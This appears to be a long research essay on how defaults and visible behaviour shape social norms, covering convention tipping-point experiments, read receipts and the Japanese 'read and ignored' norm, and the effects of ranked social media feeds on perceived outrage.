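Estimates from models and observation of how large a minority must be to overturn a convention once ranged from 10% to 40% of a group. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this by creating new conventions. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both the same picture of a face. Each pair earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

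The researchers then added people who were told to use one new name every time. In the five groups where this minority was below 25%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where the minority was between 25% and 31%, 72% to 100% of the other players were using it. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, the minorities differed by one person, and only the larger one succeeded.

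A minority this small can succeed because each player sees only a few rounds. In Centola and colleagues' model, players remember about 12 rounds and choose the name their partners used most often in those rounds. A player's chance of meeting the new name in at least seven of 12 rounds is about 1.4% if 25% of partners use it, but below 0.1% if 15% do. Each player who switches makes it likelier that others will, so a few players who happen to meet the new name often can start a cascade.

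App users who never open their settings might have a similar effect to the researchers' planted players, since neither group responds to what others do. If people judge what is usual from a few contacts, a new preset might overturn a majority sooner than the 44% in the messaging example suggests. This is speculative, because the players in the experiment earned money only by matching their partners and had no reason to prefer one name to another.

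Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to hold everywhere. They point out that established behaviour is harder to change when people are attached to it, as they often are. When they gave simulated players a bias towards the old name, the minority needed to be only slightly larger, but they didn't test this on people. Naming a face is also a convention like driving on the right, in that players wanted to match each other. The experiment didn't measure whether they thought anyone ought to use a particular name.

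### From "most people do" to "people should"

The threshold model has the same limit. The 70% in the messaging example may keep the feature on because it is more useful when others have it, or because they would feel rude turning it off. Only the second reason involves an injunctive norm, but both lead to the same 90%. Granovetter warns against inferring shared norms from a crowd's behaviour.

Güntürkün and colleagues asked about approval directly. They had 1,582 Germans read about a country where either 40% of people were registered as organ donors under an opt-in system or 99% were registered under an opt-out system. Those who read about the opt-out system perceived a stronger norm that people should donate after death. Because the system and the registration rate changed together, either could have caused the difference.

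In another of their experiments, 1,225 Swiss participants imagined that their country's planned opt-out law was already in force. Those who also read that such a law would not solve the organ shortage expected registration to be about nine percentage points lower than the others did, but perceived an equally strong norm. That difference may be too small to affect the perceived norm, or people may infer what they should do more from the law than from how many people go along with it.

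### When people know that behaviour was steered

A noticeable attempt to influence people can also suggest that few of them were behaving as desired. *Three Essays on Norms* (Bogard, 2022) describes three experiments on this, conducted with Noah Goldstein. In one, 725 Americans imagined filling in a dating profile. Those given no further information guessed that about 37% of users gave their true weight. Those who imagined reading an interview in which an employee said that most users were honest guessed 55%, while those who saw the same claim in a pop-up beside the question guessed 49%.

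In a second experiment, about reporting grades on a job-search site, the pop-up made almost no difference. Participants who saw it guessed that 62% of users were honest, while those who had no information guessed 61% and those who found the claim through their own research guessed 76%. Those who saw the pop-up also thought the company was more worried about dishonesty.

These results might only show that people distrust a company's claims about its own users, so the third experiment used a roadside sign that displays drivers' speeds. Imagining that they passed a new sign added about 5.5 percentage points to participants' estimates of how many people had been speeding before it was installed. The difference disappeared if participants learned that a computer had chosen the street at random. This supports Bogard's explanation that people take a nudge as evidence of a problem that somebody wanted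 to fix.

None of the three experiments used a default, and all of them measured guesses rather than behaviour. The participants who saw the speed sign were judging the past, while the donors in the giving experiments were judging what others would do under the default. This difference can explain why people who knew about the default expected more donations, which seems to conflict with the results of the three experiments. Someone who learns that an app has turned a feature on for everyone might reasonably conclude that few people used it before and that most people have it on now.

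Knowing about a default should matter more for what people think others want. Suppose half of an app's users like a feature. If it is off by default, 70% of those who like it turn it on, and so do 5% of those who dislike it. Of the users who have it on, 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.025), or 93%, like it. If it is on by default, 95% of those who like it keep it on, but so do 60% of those who dislike it, because they never get round to changing it. Of the users who have it on, only 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.30), or 61%, like it. An observer who knows the feature is on by default should therefore learn much less about whether a user likes it from seeing it on.

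Some people reason this way about organ donation. In *If I donate my organs it's a gift*, an interview study of people's plans under an opt-out law, people who planned to register as donors anyway said presumed consent was ambiguous. One 20-year-old woman said that "providing no objection is not actually consenting to donating".

If observers fully accounted for the effect of a default, they would infer little about what others approve of from how many people keep it, and a norm would be less likely to form. But they may not account for it enough. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) reports an experiment by Margaret Neale and three colleagues that contradicted the assumption that people who want to influence others will use defaults. People who overlook the power of defaults when trying to persuade others might also overlook it when interpreting others' behaviour, though the experiment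 did not test this.

Users can also feel pressure to keep a default even when observers fully allow for the fact that it is the default. When the feature ships on, 40% of those who dislike it turn it off, and so do 5% of those who like it. By the same calculation, 89% of users who have it off dislike it. Turning it off is therefore much stronger evidence of a user's preference than leaving it on. Someone who doesn't want to seem unfriendly might leave it on for that reason, even if everyone knows that most users never chose it. Testing this argument would require a separate study in which people judge someone who has changed a preset.

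### Hidden settings and private matters

The threshold model assumes that people can see what others do. If nobody can tell whether anyone else has the feature on, the 70% have to guess. They may guess from the preset, as the participants in the giving experiments apparently did, and keep the feature on because they assume that others do. But until someone publishes the figures or people start to talk, actual use can't reinforce or correct their guesses, so no cascade can start.

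If nobody cares what others do, even full visibility should make no difference. Suppose the 70% in the messaging example ignored other users, and half of that 70% liked the feature. Once everyone had made a decision, use would settle at 55% whether the feature shipped on or off. Until then, inertia would keep use higher if it shipped on and lower if it shipped off. Everett and colleagues likewise expect defaults to have weaker effects when people already know what to do or consider the norm irrelevant to them.

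A company could distinguish inertia from social expectation by switching the feature off by default for new users only. If the old majority persisted through inertia, many new users would leave the feature off, however many of their contacts had it on. If people cared what others did, new users whose contacts mostly had it on would be more likely to turn it on. To rule out similar tastes among contacts as the explanation, the company would need to assign the new default at random to whole groups of contacts.

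## Read receipts and the pressure to reply

A read receipt is a mark in a messaging app that shows the sender that the recipient has opened a message, which otherwise only the recipient would know. WhatsApp turns the ticks beside the message blue, and Facebook Messenger adds the word "seen".

A read receipt shows that a message was open on someone's screen, but the person may not have taken it in or been free to answer. It also misses anyone who reads the start of a message in a notification without opening the app.

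Apps differ in how much control they give the recipient. Malkin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do You See If I See?*, describe these designs:

| Design | Example | What happens when a user stops sending receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Optional and separate | Apple's iMessage | The user still sees receipts from people who send them |
| Optional and reciprocal | WhatsApp, Signal | The user stops seeing other people's receipts too |
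| Compulsory | Facebook Messenger, Instagram and Telegram, as of January 2022 | Users cannot stop sending them |

The presets differ as well: receipts are opt-out on WhatsApp and opt-in on iMessage.

Read receipts could affect norms about whether people should let others see that they have read a message, and about how soon they should reply after reading one. Most of the research is about replying.

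### Why silence means more

Suppose 100 people have each left a friend's message unanswered for an hour. Seventy haven't seen it, 20 have seen it but are busy, and 10 have seen it and don't want to answer. Without read receipts, a sender who knew these figures would put the chance of being ignored at 10%. If the app marks the message as read, the sender can rule out the 70 who haven't seen it, and the chance rises to 10 in 30, or 33%. The recipient has behaved the same way in both cases, but with a receipt can no longer claim not to have seen the message.

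Recipients can restore some of the doubt by leaving messages unopened. If five of the 10 reluctant friends do this, a message marked as read has a 20% chance of being ignored (5 in 25), and an unread one has a 7% chance (5 in 75).

In 2015, Hoyle, Das and colleagues surveyed 402 American users of Facebook Messenger for *Was my message read?* (2017). They asked people to describe a time when they felt uncomfortable because someone hadn't read their message right away, and another when someone had read it but not answered. They then sorted the answers by feeling and by the explanation the sender gave.

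| What senders described | Message unread | Message read but unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Felt upset or angry | 30% | 43% |
| Felt slighted or ignored | 13% | 27% |
| Thought the recipient was busy | 24% | 12% |
| Thought the recipient was ignoring them on purpose | 15% | 28% |

These figures show that senders explain silence less charitably when they know the recipient has opened the message. They don't measure how often receipts upset people, because the question asked for uncomfortable occasions.

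In a separate survey of recipients, 294 people knew that senders could at least sometimes see when they had read a message. Of these, 201 (68%) had avoided opening a message for that reason. When Hoyle and colleagues asked those 201 why, 68% said they had wanted to pretend they never saw it, and 41% said they already owed the sender a reply and didn't want to reveal that they had been on Facebook. Of the 294, 28% had opened a message on purpose so that the sender would see that they had.

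Lynden and Rasmussen (2017), in *Exploring the impact of 'read receipts' in mobile instant messaging*, found even more avoidance among humanities students in Copenhagen. Of about 100 students who used messaging apps, 93% sometimes left a message unopened so that it wouldn't show as read. Asked how they reacted to receiving messages, 36% said they felt pressed to respond, 30% felt guilty and 22% said they didn't care about receipts. Over a third didn't know how to change the read receipt setting. The sample was small and consisted of whoever was willing to answer, including members of Facebook groups for communication students, who may think about messaging more than most people do.

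A feeling of pressure becomes a norm only when people also hold beliefs about what others do and expect. Lynden and Rasmussen found signs of such beliefs in ten interviews. Their interviewees expected other people to reply about as fast as they would themselves, and considered those who took longer rude or "bad at responding". But because everyone takes their own speed as the standard, two friends with different habits may each think they are following the rule.

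Recipients may also overestimate what senders expect. Hoyle and colleagues cite research by Mai and colleagues in which recipients felt more obliged to answer a message they had read than senders thought they were. It is also unclear whether people who feel obliged reply sooner. *What makes IM users (un)responsive* (Lee, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which people's sense of obligation did not predict how responsive they were.

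### LINE and "read and ignored"

People in Japan call reading a message without replying *kidoku mushi*, or "read and ignored". The expression comes from LINE, a messaging app that launched in 2011 and became the main one among young Japanese people. *Nobody Read or Reply Your Messages* (Kato, Kato and Ozawa, 2017) says LINE introduced read receipts so that people could check on each other after that year's earthquake. If so, LINE designed the receipts for safety, and people came to use them to tell when someone was not answering.

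Kato and colleagues asked 317 Japanese students how long they could wait for a reply before negative feelings set in, and found that the feelings came sooner when the message was marked as read. *A Study of High School Students' Cognition about Communication through LINE* (Tokioka, Satoh and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 423 pupils and identified six themes from answers that tended to go together. Two were "anxiety about being ignored" and "obsession with quick reply", and two others were ease and a sense of being close.

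The most informative of the Japanese studies is Kubota and Matsuzawa's *中学生のチャットによるコミュニケーションのプロセス* (2018), which compares how junior-high pupils communicate in one-to-one and group chats on LINE. In a lesson, pupils imagined that a friend had sent them a complaint about a sports-day event, and considered how they would respond, first in a one-to-one chat and then in a group of ten. The analysis covered 63 pupils who regularly used LINE's group chats.

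Pupils felt obliged to reply in the one-to-one chat. One explained that if you don't answer a message after it shows as read, the friend will demand to know why you ignored it. Pupils tolerated silence in the group, where LINE's receipts don't identify who has read a message. One pupil remarked that nobody would know whose "read" mark it was.

The pupils, the app and the message were the same in both cases, so differences between users can't explain the result. The result fits the idea that silence offends when the sender can see who is being silent. But in a group, somebody else can answer, and pupils gave this as another reason for staying silent. Separating the two explanations would have required a group chat that named its readers.

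Some reports describe punishment for breaking the rule. Kanoh's 2015 conference paper on hierarchies among LINE users, *LINE カーストの形成*, reports that groups often shut out members who don't reply at once. It also describes an attack in Hiroshima prefecture in October 2013, in which four boys seriously injured a 19-year-old after he ignored a LINE message from one of them. The paper doesn't count such cases, and its data come from 17 students, so it shows that severe punishment occurs but not how common it is.

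Leaving a message unopened can cause trouble too. Yonezawa's *若者のLINE既読無視や未読無視に対する気分状態について*, a study of young people's moods when others ignore them on LINE, links bullying and school refusal to messages being "read and ignored" and also to their being "unread and ignored" (*midoku mushi*). Once senders know that people avoid opening messages, leaving one unread is no longer a reliable excuse for not replying.

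Okamoto's *A study of the trouble which happens in a friend relation* found that Japanese university students associated negative feelings with reading a message without replying, but also recognised that there could be an understandable reason for it.

It is unclear how long after LINE's launch the rule appeared. Murakami (2018), in *スマホ利用によるコミュニケーションの変容（上）*, a study of how smartphones have changed communication, recalls that students were not yet concerned about it in autumn 2014. But the Hiroshima attack had happened a year earlier, so this recollection doesn't establish when the rule appeared nationwide.

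Murakami also asked first-year students each year whether they would use LINE or a phone call to invite a friend out. The share choosing LINE rose from 62% in 2015 to 98% in 2017. One student explained that a call puts pressure on a friend to come, while a LINE message is easier to refuse or ignore. So even with read receipts, a message can feel less demanding than a call.

### Who keeps the preset

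The LINE studies don't show how much the default matters. Malkin and colleagues surveyed 802 American adults in 2023, 320 of them about messaging. In the app they used most, 34% had read receipts on, 37% had them off, and 8% had them on only for some people. Among WhatsApp users, 62% had receipts on, compared with 26% of iMessage users.

The gap is in the same direction as the presets. Almost half of participants (47%) said they had kept their preset, and more than nine in ten of those said they wouldn't change it. But 38% had changed the setting, far more than the share of people who switch search engines when asked to choose. Many users evidently notice receipts and have a view about them. The remaining 15% couldn't remember whether they had changed the setting.

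Participants did not agree on any norm. Malkin and colleagues asked the 273 people whose main app had read receipts whether there were any social norms about receipts. About 43% said there were none or that they knew of none. Another 14% said that most people probably have receipts off, and 8% said that most have them on. Only 25 people, or 9%, mentioned an expectation of a prompt reply.

The 9% is much lower than the 36% of Copenhagen students who felt pressed to respond, but the questions were different. The Copenhagen students chose from a list of feelings, whereas the Americans had to think of a norm themselves. A question about norms "related to read receipts" could also lead people to think about the setting rather than about replies. The 9% is therefore better treated as a minimum. Still, if American adults considered reading without replying as serious an offence as Japanese schoolchildren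 do, more of them would probably have mentioned it.

### An experiment with equal effort

Malkin and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants imagined installing new apps and choosing their settings. Some chose settings for read receipts, others for showing whose profiles they had viewed on a social network, and others for showing when they had watched recordings from a home camera. The researchers randomized whether the feature was on or off by default. In one version, participants read that receipts were off by default and chose between "Yes, enable read receipts" and "No, keep read receipts disabled".

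The default had no statistically significant effect. Across the three kinds of app, a default of "off" multiplied the odds of sharing the information by 0.72. The odds are the number of people who share it divided by the number who don't. If 50% would share it with the default "on", 42% would share it with the default "off". The standard error gives a 95% confidence interval for the multiplier of about 0.45 to 1.17, so in that example the share with the default "off" could be from 31% to 54%.

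The result is therefore evidence against an effect as large as the published average for defaults (equivalent to a multiplier of about 0.34), but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

Malkin and colleagues suspect that the default mattered little because keeping it and changing it took equal effort. In a real app, someone who wants to change the setting has to know it exists, find it and bother to change it. In the study, everybody had to answer, and either answer took one click. This points to effort among the three proposed causes of default effects (effort, advice and loss).

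The experiment can't confirm this, because it had no version in which changing the default was harder. The experiment may also have weakened the other causes, because participants had little reason to take advice from the maker of an imaginary app or to feel that they already owned its settings. Equal effort doesn't always remove a default's effect. In the giving experiments by Everett and colleagues, participants had to click an answer either way, yet more of them donated when donating was the default. People may have firmer opinions about read receipts than about how much of a surprise bonus to give away.

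### When seeing requires being seen

The same experiment tested the reciprocal design that WhatsApp uses. When sending and receiving had separate switches, 43% of the messaging participants chose to send receipts and 62% chose to receive them. When one switch controlled both, 48% turned it on. Some people therefore revealed more than they otherwise would have, while others gave up information they wanted. Across all three kinds of app, the single switch multiplied the odds of sharing by 2.8, with other factors held constant.

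Another design let people send receipts only to those who also sent them, and 33% of the messaging participants chose it. Whether they send receipts depends on what others do, as in the threshold model, where a feature can settle at either high or low use. But under this design, each person responds to individual contacts rather than to the share of all users who send receipts.

Most participants considered the single switch very fair. Among those who compared it with separate switches for messaging, almost three times as many preferred the single switch, often because it was simpler. Some who had separate switches sent receipts anyway because they felt uncomfortable seeing what others had read without sharing the same information. The reciprocal design seems to draw on a sense of fairness that people already had.

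Reciprocity could explain part of the gap between WhatsApp and iMessage, since only WhatsApp users lose the ability to see other people's receipts when they turn off their own. But in the experiment, reciprocity raised the share of people sending receipts by five percentage points, and the gap between the apps is 36 points. The effort of changing a real setting may account for some of the rest, as may differences between the apps' users, who were not randomly assigned.

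Norms also depend on an app's purpose. LinkedIn and TikTok both have a setting that lets users see who viewed their profile only if they reveal their own visits. Of the users Malkin and colleagues asked about norms, 21% on LinkedIn mentioned an expectation to leave this setting on, compared with 1% on TikTok. One participant explained that LinkedIn is for jobs, so people want to know who is looking at them.

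### Older rules about being available

People felt pressure to reply quickly even before read receipts came to their phones. Kanoh published a book about children with "instant-reply syndrome" in 2009, two years before the messaging app LINE existed. Murakami cites work from 2008 on young Japanese people who judged how close a friendship was by how fast the friend answered texts. Receipts can't have created that expectation, though they may have strengthened it by showing when the recipient had read a message and could have started to reply.

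People made excuses to avoid contact long before read receipts. *Young Adults, Mobile Messaging, and the Negotiation of (Un)Availability* (Mannell, 2020) compares messaging with the etiquette of house visits in the 19th century. A household could turn away a visitor by saying that the person they had come to see was "not at home", and this was an acceptable lie. People later used a fairly narrow range of excuses to get out of telephone calls. "I didn't see your message" is a similar excuse, but a read receipt can show that it's false.

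Mannell interviewed 39 young adults and found that they disagreed about what had replaced the old rules. Many thought that anyone who had opened a message must answer quickly, while others thought it ruder to leave the message unopened. One 19-year-old said she would much rather a friend read her message without replying than leave it unread, because once it was read she knew a reply would come eventually. Two men knew that many people felt pressure from receipts to reply, but they thought this expectation unhelpful and didn't follow it. Another interviewee said she no longer cared about receipts, then admitted that she was indignant when someone read her message and didn't respond.

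This disagreement fits the American survey better than the Japanese classroom. Friends can work out their own rules in private, and one pair's rule may never spread to anyone else. Schoolchildren who see each other every day and share group chats may find it easier to enforce a common rule.

All of these studies rely on what people remember, imagine or say about themselves. None compares reply times or expectations in the same group before and after an app added receipts. The closest evidence comes from one of Lynden and Rasmussen's interviewees, who recalled being annoyed when an app introduced receipts because he felt under pressure to read his messages.

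Some of Mannell's interviews also suggest that the pressure can arise from the friendship itself. Erin, a student from Singapore, often took up to a week to answer close friends at home. She believed they understood, since their conversations were serious and needed thought. But they told her that, because they could no longer see her in person, they took the delays as a sign that she was drifting away. Erin now replies within two days.

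## Social media feeds and what people think others believe

Someone who is unsure what a friend expects can ask. But most people never meet the strangers whose posts they read on social media, so their feed may be their main evidence of what those strangers think.

The order of a feed is a default. Twitter originally had a chronological feed, which showed people the posts of accounts they followed, newest first, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). A ranked feed starts with the posts the user is most likely to respond to. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues surveyed American users of X (formerly Twitter) in 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). The ranked feed was the default, and 76% of those surveyed used it. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the 76% doesn't measure the default's effect.

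A feed could change norms in two ways. People learn what to post from the likes and shares they get, and readers judge what is normal from the posts the ranking shows them.

### How ranking selects a sample of people

Ranking starts from predictions of how a user will respond to each post. As Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter was predicting ten kinds of response in April 2023. They included reposting, replying, watching a video and staying on a post for at least two minutes. A simple way to combine such predictions is to multiply each probability *p* by a weight *w* for how much the company values that response:

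score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*p*₁₀

The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

Suppose the accounts a user follows have written 200 new posts, 20 of which express outrage, and she has time to read 20. In a chronological feed, she would see about two outraged posts. Now suppose the feed is ranked, and outraged posts score half a standard deviation higher on average than the others, with scores in both groups following bell curves. Her top 20 would include about four outraged posts. She would see outrage in 20% of posts instead of 10%, although nobody she follows has become angrier.

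Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in a ranked feed and in a chronological one. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological one. News organisations wrote 11% of the ranked posts and 27% of the chronological ones, while political activists wrote 27% and 22%. A reader who judges public opinion by the ranked feed is therefore relying on posts that are unusually popular and more often written by activists than those in the chronological feed.

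Readers don't necessarily want to see the posts they respond to. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten posts in the ranked feeds of 806 American Twitter users, along with the ten latest posts from accounts they followed. The users then judged all the posts in random order. They thought the people who wrote the ranked posts were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. Ranked posts also expressed more hostility towards political opponents (0.24) and made readers feel worse about their own opponents (0.17). Overall, users wanted to see the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06), but they wanted to see the ranked political posts less (0.18).

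Whether hostility itself attracts responses is less clear. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* that political posts on X drew more responses than other posts, but the most hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten posts that each user said they most wanted to see. It had less anger and hostility, mainly because it included fewer posts from the user's opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by what people say they want might therefore give them a calmer feed but show them less of what their opponents think.

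### Learning from likes

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of the users had tweeted about the US Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines had removed from a plane by force. The researchers trained software to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish.

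When a user's outraged tweets drew twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2 to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. At that rate, someone who normally posts 50 outraged tweets a month would post only about one more, even with twice the usual feedback every day. The effect was larger among users with a shorter history on Twitter, who may still have been learning what their followers liked.

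In both groups of users, getting more likes than expected predicted more outrage. Getting fewer than expected predicted less outrage in only one group. If people learn more reliably from gaining likes than from missing them, they may keep expressing outrage out of habit after it stops getting likes.

Social media users learn what their followers reward from the likes they get, and what is usual from the posts they read. Brady and colleagues found that users whose contacts had more extreme politics expressed more outrage, even after controlling for the users' own politics. These users' outrage also depended less on recent likes, possibly because they had already learned the norm in their network. But outraged people may also choose to follow extreme accounts.

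To separate these explanations, the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network, then repeatedly chose whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one. When nine of the 12 tweets were outraged, the odds were about five to one that a participant would first choose the outraged tweet. When all 12 were neutral, the odds were about 1.6 to one that the first choice would be the neutral tweet. Participants had not yet received any likes, so they must have been relying on the 12 tweets.

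People can evidently pick up a descriptive norm from a very short feed. The experiments don't show that participants approved of the outrage, because the researchers had told them to learn what the network preferred and rewarded them for collecting likes. The experiments also measured what participants posted, not what they felt.

Ranking affects this route too, because a post can collect likes only from people who see it. If a company's ranking shows outraged posts to more people, their writers will get more likes even if the share of readers who approve stays the same. (Developers also use people's approval as a reward when they train AI assistants.)

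### Overestimating other people's outrage

Readers can also misjudge the posts they see. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were when they posted, then asked other people to judge this from the posts. Brady reports in a summary of the work that observers inferred more outrage than the users said they had felt. People who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated the outrage more.

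In later experiments, some participants read a feed full of posts whose outrage people tend to overestimate. Compared with the other participants, they judged the whole network to be more outraged, more politically extreme and more hostile towards the other side. They also thought outrage was more socially appropriate there.

Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated some of the data in three of the original paper's five studies. The reported effects remained after Carriere corrected the error, including the effect on perceived appropriateness (regression coefficient of 0.67).

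Judging what is appropriate in a network is close to judging an injunctive norm, so these experiments are direct evidence that a feed's content can change what people think others approve of. However, the researchers assembled the feeds themselves, so the results don't show how much a company's ranking changes these beliefs.

The effects of ranking and misjudgement can add up. In the earlier example, ranking raised the share of outraged posts that the user saw from 10% to 20%. If she also mistakes two of the 16 calm posts for outraged ones, she will estimate the share at 30%, three times the true figure.

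She could try to correct for this. Milli and colleagues cite a survey in which American adults said they believed platforms amplify hostile and emotional content. But a reader who believes this in general still doesn't know how far to discount a particular feed. In Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023), Brady advises people to remember that divisive posts don't always reflect how the average person in their network feels. If enough users forget this, they may post more angrily or keep quiet to fit in with a majority that doesn't exist.

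### Experiments on people's own feeds

If feeds shape what people believe about each other, changing a feed should change those beliefs. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds during the 2020 American election. Gauthier and colleagues switched some X users to chronological feeds and others from chronological to ranked feeds. Piccardi and colleagues kept X's ranked feed but moved posts up or down if they combined several kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party and support for political violence. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new rankings that favoured constructive or informative posts.

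All four teams measured affective polarisation, or hostility towards the other political party.

| Study | Users and duration | What changed | No detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Consenting Facebook and Instagram users; three months | Less time on the platforms; more political and untrustworthy content; less uncivil content on Facebook | Polarisation, political attitudes |
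| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users; ten days, seven with altered feeds | Warmth towards the other party; anger and sadness while reading | Time on X, likes, reposts; emotions in the final survey |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X; six months | Slightly less polarisation; more bad experiences on the platforms; more time on X, less on the other two | Well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, perceived support for it |
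| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users; seven weeks | Ranking on: more use of X, more conservative views and follow lists. Ranking off: nothing clear | Partisanship, polarisation, well-being |

A chronological feed changes many things at once, so the effect of any one change is hard to isolate. The Facebook users saw fewer slurs but more untrustworthy content, and these changes could have opposite effects on polarisation. A companion trial removed only reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users and also found no change in polarisation over three months (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2023).

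Piccardi and colleagues changed the feed more selectively. After a week with hostile posts moved down, participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). With more hostile posts near the top, they felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). About three-quarters said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

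The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees, and reduced a broader index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. This result is closer to the Facebook results than calling one "an effect" and the other "no effect" implies. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect of changing Facebook's ranking for a month and a half at less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a nationwide rise in polarisation of 1.1.

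If an effect of 0.03 were added every six weeks, the total would reach 1.1 in under five years. There is no evidence that effects accumulate this way, but short trials can't rule it out. The Integrity Institute concludes that the Facebook trials were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarisation, though it sees other reasons to doubt that social media has done so.

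Polarisation is not a norm, however, because people can dislike the other party whatever they believe about anyone else's views. Among the outcomes in the table, only perceived support for partisan violence concerns what people think others believe, and it showed no detectable change. This is only weak evidence against the ranking route, because four of the five new rankings aimed to reduce polarisation and the fifth aimed to inform people about the news. The rankings also did not apply on phones, where participants could still see their usual feeds.

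### Turning ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues could test the effects of both turning ranking on and turning it off because 24% of their participants had been using the chronological feed. They randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other, so some people had to switch in each direction.

Among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

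Among the 3,759 people who started with the ranked feed, turning it off moved the same index by only 0.02, which could be chance. This group was three times as large as the other one, so a small sample can't explain the result. The published figures imply a confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, so turning ranking off did not cause an opposite shift as large as the one from turning it on.

One possible explanation is that switching to the ranked feed changed whom people followed. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Once a user follows an account, its posts also appear in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of those who had switched would contain 60% more posts by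 conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed. Turning ranking off had no clear effect on whom people followed.

This shows how a ranked feed could keep influencing users after they turn it off. The effect would last through the user's own list of accounts, rather than through what other people do, as in the threshold model.

Follow lists may not explain the whole difference, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may respond to ranking differently from people who had kept the default. The difference remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not measure traits such as a desire for control. Also, no one in the experiment turned ranking on and then off again. A better test would give chronological users a ranked feed for some weeks and then switch it off for all of them, restoring the original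 follow list for only half.

### What a trial on individuals can miss

All four experiments changed some users' feeds while most of the people around them kept theirs. This barely affects the feedback route, because changing what a user reads doesn't change who sees what she writes. Other people's feeds still rank her posts, so outrage gets her as many likes as before. The people she reads are also still writing for an audience with ranked feeds.

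A simple model shows what such a trial could miss even if people responded only to what they read. Suppose that 4% of people's posts would be outraged if they never saw any outrage, and that each percentage point of outrage they see adds 0.3 points to what they post. Suppose also that ranking doubles the share of outrage that readers see. If *y* is the percentage of all posts that are outraged, it settles where:

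*y* = 4 + 0.3 × 2*y*

This gives 10%, so users see 20%.

| Who has which feed | Outrage the user sees | Outrage the user posts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a ranked feed | 20% | 10% |
| One user gets a chronological feed | 10% | 7% |
| Everyone gets a chronological feed | 5.7% | 5.7% |

With these invented numbers, a trial on scattered individuals would show the fall from 10% to 7% but miss the further fall to 5.7%. The more strongly people respond to each other, the more such a trial misses.

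It could miss even more of an effect on an injunctive norm. Suppose a user with a calmer feed doesn't join in when her friends condemn someone. Her friends have seen the usual amount of outrage and may still think badly of her for staying silent, so she may be right to go on believing that people expect her to join in.

Adding more users to the experiment doesn't solve the problem. Twitter kept a random group of accounts on chronological feeds for years, with nearly two million of them active each day, but their users still read posts by people with ranked feeds and wrote for them. The effects of ranking can spread to this control group, as in a trial on customers of one café.

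Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopts them, partly because writers would adapt to what the ranking rewards. But writers might instead find ways to score well without becoming less hostile. Testing this prediction would require changing the feeds of whole groups of people who mostly read each other, and trials of AI assistants' defaults may need to use groups for the same reason.

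### Products that people use but wish did not exist

What people want can also depend on whether they would change alone or along with everyone else. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The amount depended on what other students at their university would do.

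| Who would deactivate | Average payment needed, TikTok (371 users) | Average payment needed, Instagram (235 users) |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | $55 | $47 |
| The student, after the researchers had asked all the other participating students to do so for money | $39 | $37 |
| All participating students, including the one answering | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative figures mean that the average user would pay for everyone to deactivate. The share willing to pay was 60% among TikTok users and 46% among Instagram users.

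Because people dislike being left out, they can value an account and still want everyone to lose it. Compared with a university where nobody has TikTok, using it when everyone else does is worth −$24 to the average user, and giving it up alone is worth −$79, which is $55 less. The average user therefore keeps TikTok but would prefer that nobody at the university had it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they asked students why they still used the platforms, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

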